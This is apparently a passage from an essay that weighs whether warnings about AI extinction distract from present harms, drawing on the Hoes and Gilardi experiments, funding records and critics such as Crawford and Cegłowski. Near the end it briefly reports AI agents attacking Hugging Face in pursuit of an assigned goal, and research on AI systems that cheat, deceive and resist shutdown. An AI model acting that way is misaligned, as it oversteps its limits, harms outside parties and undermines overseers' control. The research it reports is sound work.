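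Hanson was probably right about the deep learning of 2016, but his argument did not hold for what came next, because large language models separated the expensive training from the everyday use. A company trains the model once on a vast amount of text, and then even a shopkeeper with no data can use it to write a letter, so the technology is useful to small users as well as large ones.

Hanson's claim about the world economy won't be decided until the end of 2036. The two companies' revenue is still only about 0.1% of world output. He was arguing against an estimate that computers might take over 47% of American jobs, about 75 million, in a decade or two. Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). US unemployment was 4.0% in November. A crash could still come,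 but ten years after the forecast it would not be "soon". ITIF's *Are We in the Middle of an AI Boom or Bubble?* (2026) summarises an article in which ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, thought AI might have "a few hiccups" before years of growth.

### The charge of distraction

Ng expected AI to take many people's jobs. According to Stanford GSB (2017), he said in March 2017 that hype about evil AI was being used to "whitewash" the much more serious issue of job displacement, and that Silicon Valley ought to own up to it.

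In *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* (New York Times, June 2016), Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote that warnings about the singularity had attracted "millions of dollars" and a multitude of conferences. She called these warnings "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", starting with discrimination built into software that sorts people. That October, Crawford and Calo (2016) made this case to scientists in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, published in Nature. They had helped organise that year's White House workshops on AI and had noticed that there was no agreed way to measure the effects of AI systems on people over time.

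Crawford and Calo gave several examples of harm. The news organisation ProPublica had found that software many judges used to estimate the risk of reoffending was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as white ones. A medical system that predicted complications from pneumonia told doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent those patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training records as people who needed further care. Crawford and Calo wanted funders to pay for research that would catch such errors by studying the hospital as well as the software.

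Cegłowski's version was about the people who run the industry. In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, published on his site Idle Words, he explained how the worry could take over a person's priorities. On this reasoning, if trillions of future lives are at stake, even a tiny chance of saving them outweighs malaria, poverty and war, and "it's not rational to work on any other problem". He compared this to physicists at the first atomic test who thought only about whether it might ignite the atmosphere and forgot that they were making nuclear weapons. He thought the pressing questions were how people would use machine learning to exploit one another and who would control the surveillance that supplies its data.

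All of these harms were real, and the critics were right to draw attention to them, but that doesn't settle whether fear of superintelligence made people neglect them.

### Testing it on readers

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the idea on 10,800 people in three online experiments in February, May and June 2024. They describe the experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British.

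They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with opening paragraphs, one group about catastrophe from AI, one about its immediate harms, and one about its benefits. The fourth read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that only the subject would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

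As intended, the headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one. If they also distracted readers from immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from those of people who had read nothing. The adjusted P-value corrects for the many hypotheses in the project, and researchers usually treat a result as significant if this value is below 0.05.

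| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (P < 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Seriousness | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

Only one of the six results suggests distraction, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. It disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test on a larger sample. That sample had no British participants, so a British effect remains possible, though there is no particular reason to expect one.

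Sample size does not seriously weaken the finding of no significant effect. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the 95% range for the effect on seriousness ratings in the June experiment between −0.2 and +0.4 on a ten-point scale, so a fall of more than about a fifth of a point is unlikely. Whatever they had read, participants also rated AI as both more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophes and more likely to do so.

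*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found something similar from the campaigners' side. It tested messages on 1,063 people, and reported that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public engagement and that concern about AI rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If the two kinds of warning do compete for the public's attention, warnings about present harms seem to be getting more of it.

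### What the experiments leave open

A LessWrong post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, took the result as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

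Her caution is right, because rating scales don't make people choose between concerns. A participant can give bias and extinction ten points each, but a foundation has limited money and a senator has limited time. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, while the critics were complaining about years of coverage. And Crawford, Calo and Cegłowski were mostly talking about researchers, funders and executives, whom Hoes and Gilardi did not study. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can hide documented harms.

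The evidence about institutions is thinner and mixed. Biden's executive order of October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous models. Funding for work on present harms also continued. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $0.57 million over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for similar work. Grants take months to arrange, so the 2023 commitments may partly reflect decisions made before the statement, and nobody knows how much the foundations would have given without it.

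Britain's November 2023 AI Safety Summit is better evidence for the critics. Of its four round tables on risk, three dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness together. The organisers said other international bodies and national governments were already handling those issues. New US state laws on frontier AI also concentrate on catastrophes. But Congress has passed no law on frontier models, while its Take It Down Act of 2025 addresses a present harm, sexual deepfakes.

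People who don't want AI regulated at all may oppose action on both present and future harms. Trump's revocation of Biden's order removed its provisions on bias along with those on safety. Vance used Crawford's word "hand-wringing" to argue for less scrutiny of AI, though she had wanted more. Higgins's paper treats concern about AI's effect on jobs, which Ng considered the real problem, as one more panic.

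The best available evidence contradicts the claim that warnings about extinction make the public care less about present harms. It is still unclear whether the warnings divert money and lawmakers' time from those harms. A good test would compare grants, hearings and staff across countries or years in which attention to catastrophe differed for reasons unrelated to present harms.

### Self-serving or exaggerated?

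Some critics now suspect AI companies' motives. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* that powerful technology figures who sign warnings about AI's superpowers distract people from the wealth and power they themselves stand to gain. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says that companies present AGI as the next big step with little more than speculation to support the claim.

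*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, questions several steps in the argument that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. Such talk may not have caused the rush of investment, because ChatGPT could explain both. More investment would not necessarily draw attention from present harms either. The paper does accept that executives could draw attention from those harms by resisting regulation while advocating self-regulation.

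Burrell is right that a warning can also work as an advertisement, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful. But that explains only the executives' signatures. Hinton gave up a job at Google to speak, and Bengio is an academic. Several of the companies also lobbied hard against the strict laws that the fear produced, so they did not act as if frightening people served them well. A selfish motive would also have no bearing on whether the warning is true.

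Other sceptics think the danger is exaggerated because AI is only a tool. According to a February 2026 essay in RealClearWorld, AI "has no agency" and "doesn't spontaneously develop goals", so its risks come from misuse, poor testing and bad incentives. Five months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while pursuing a goal that people had given them. This fits the essay's claim about goals but makes its claim about agency harder to defend. The essay still recommends mandatory testing before federal agencies buy high-risk systems.

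People are still discovering Cegłowski's talk. In June 2026, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended it and quoted his line that AI risk is "string theory for computer programmers", interesting but "completely inaccessible to experiment". The quotation omits his qualifier, "given our current technology". His claim was mostly true in 2016, but researchers now run experiments on AI systems that cheat, deceive and resist shutdown, and they publish how often these behaviors occur.
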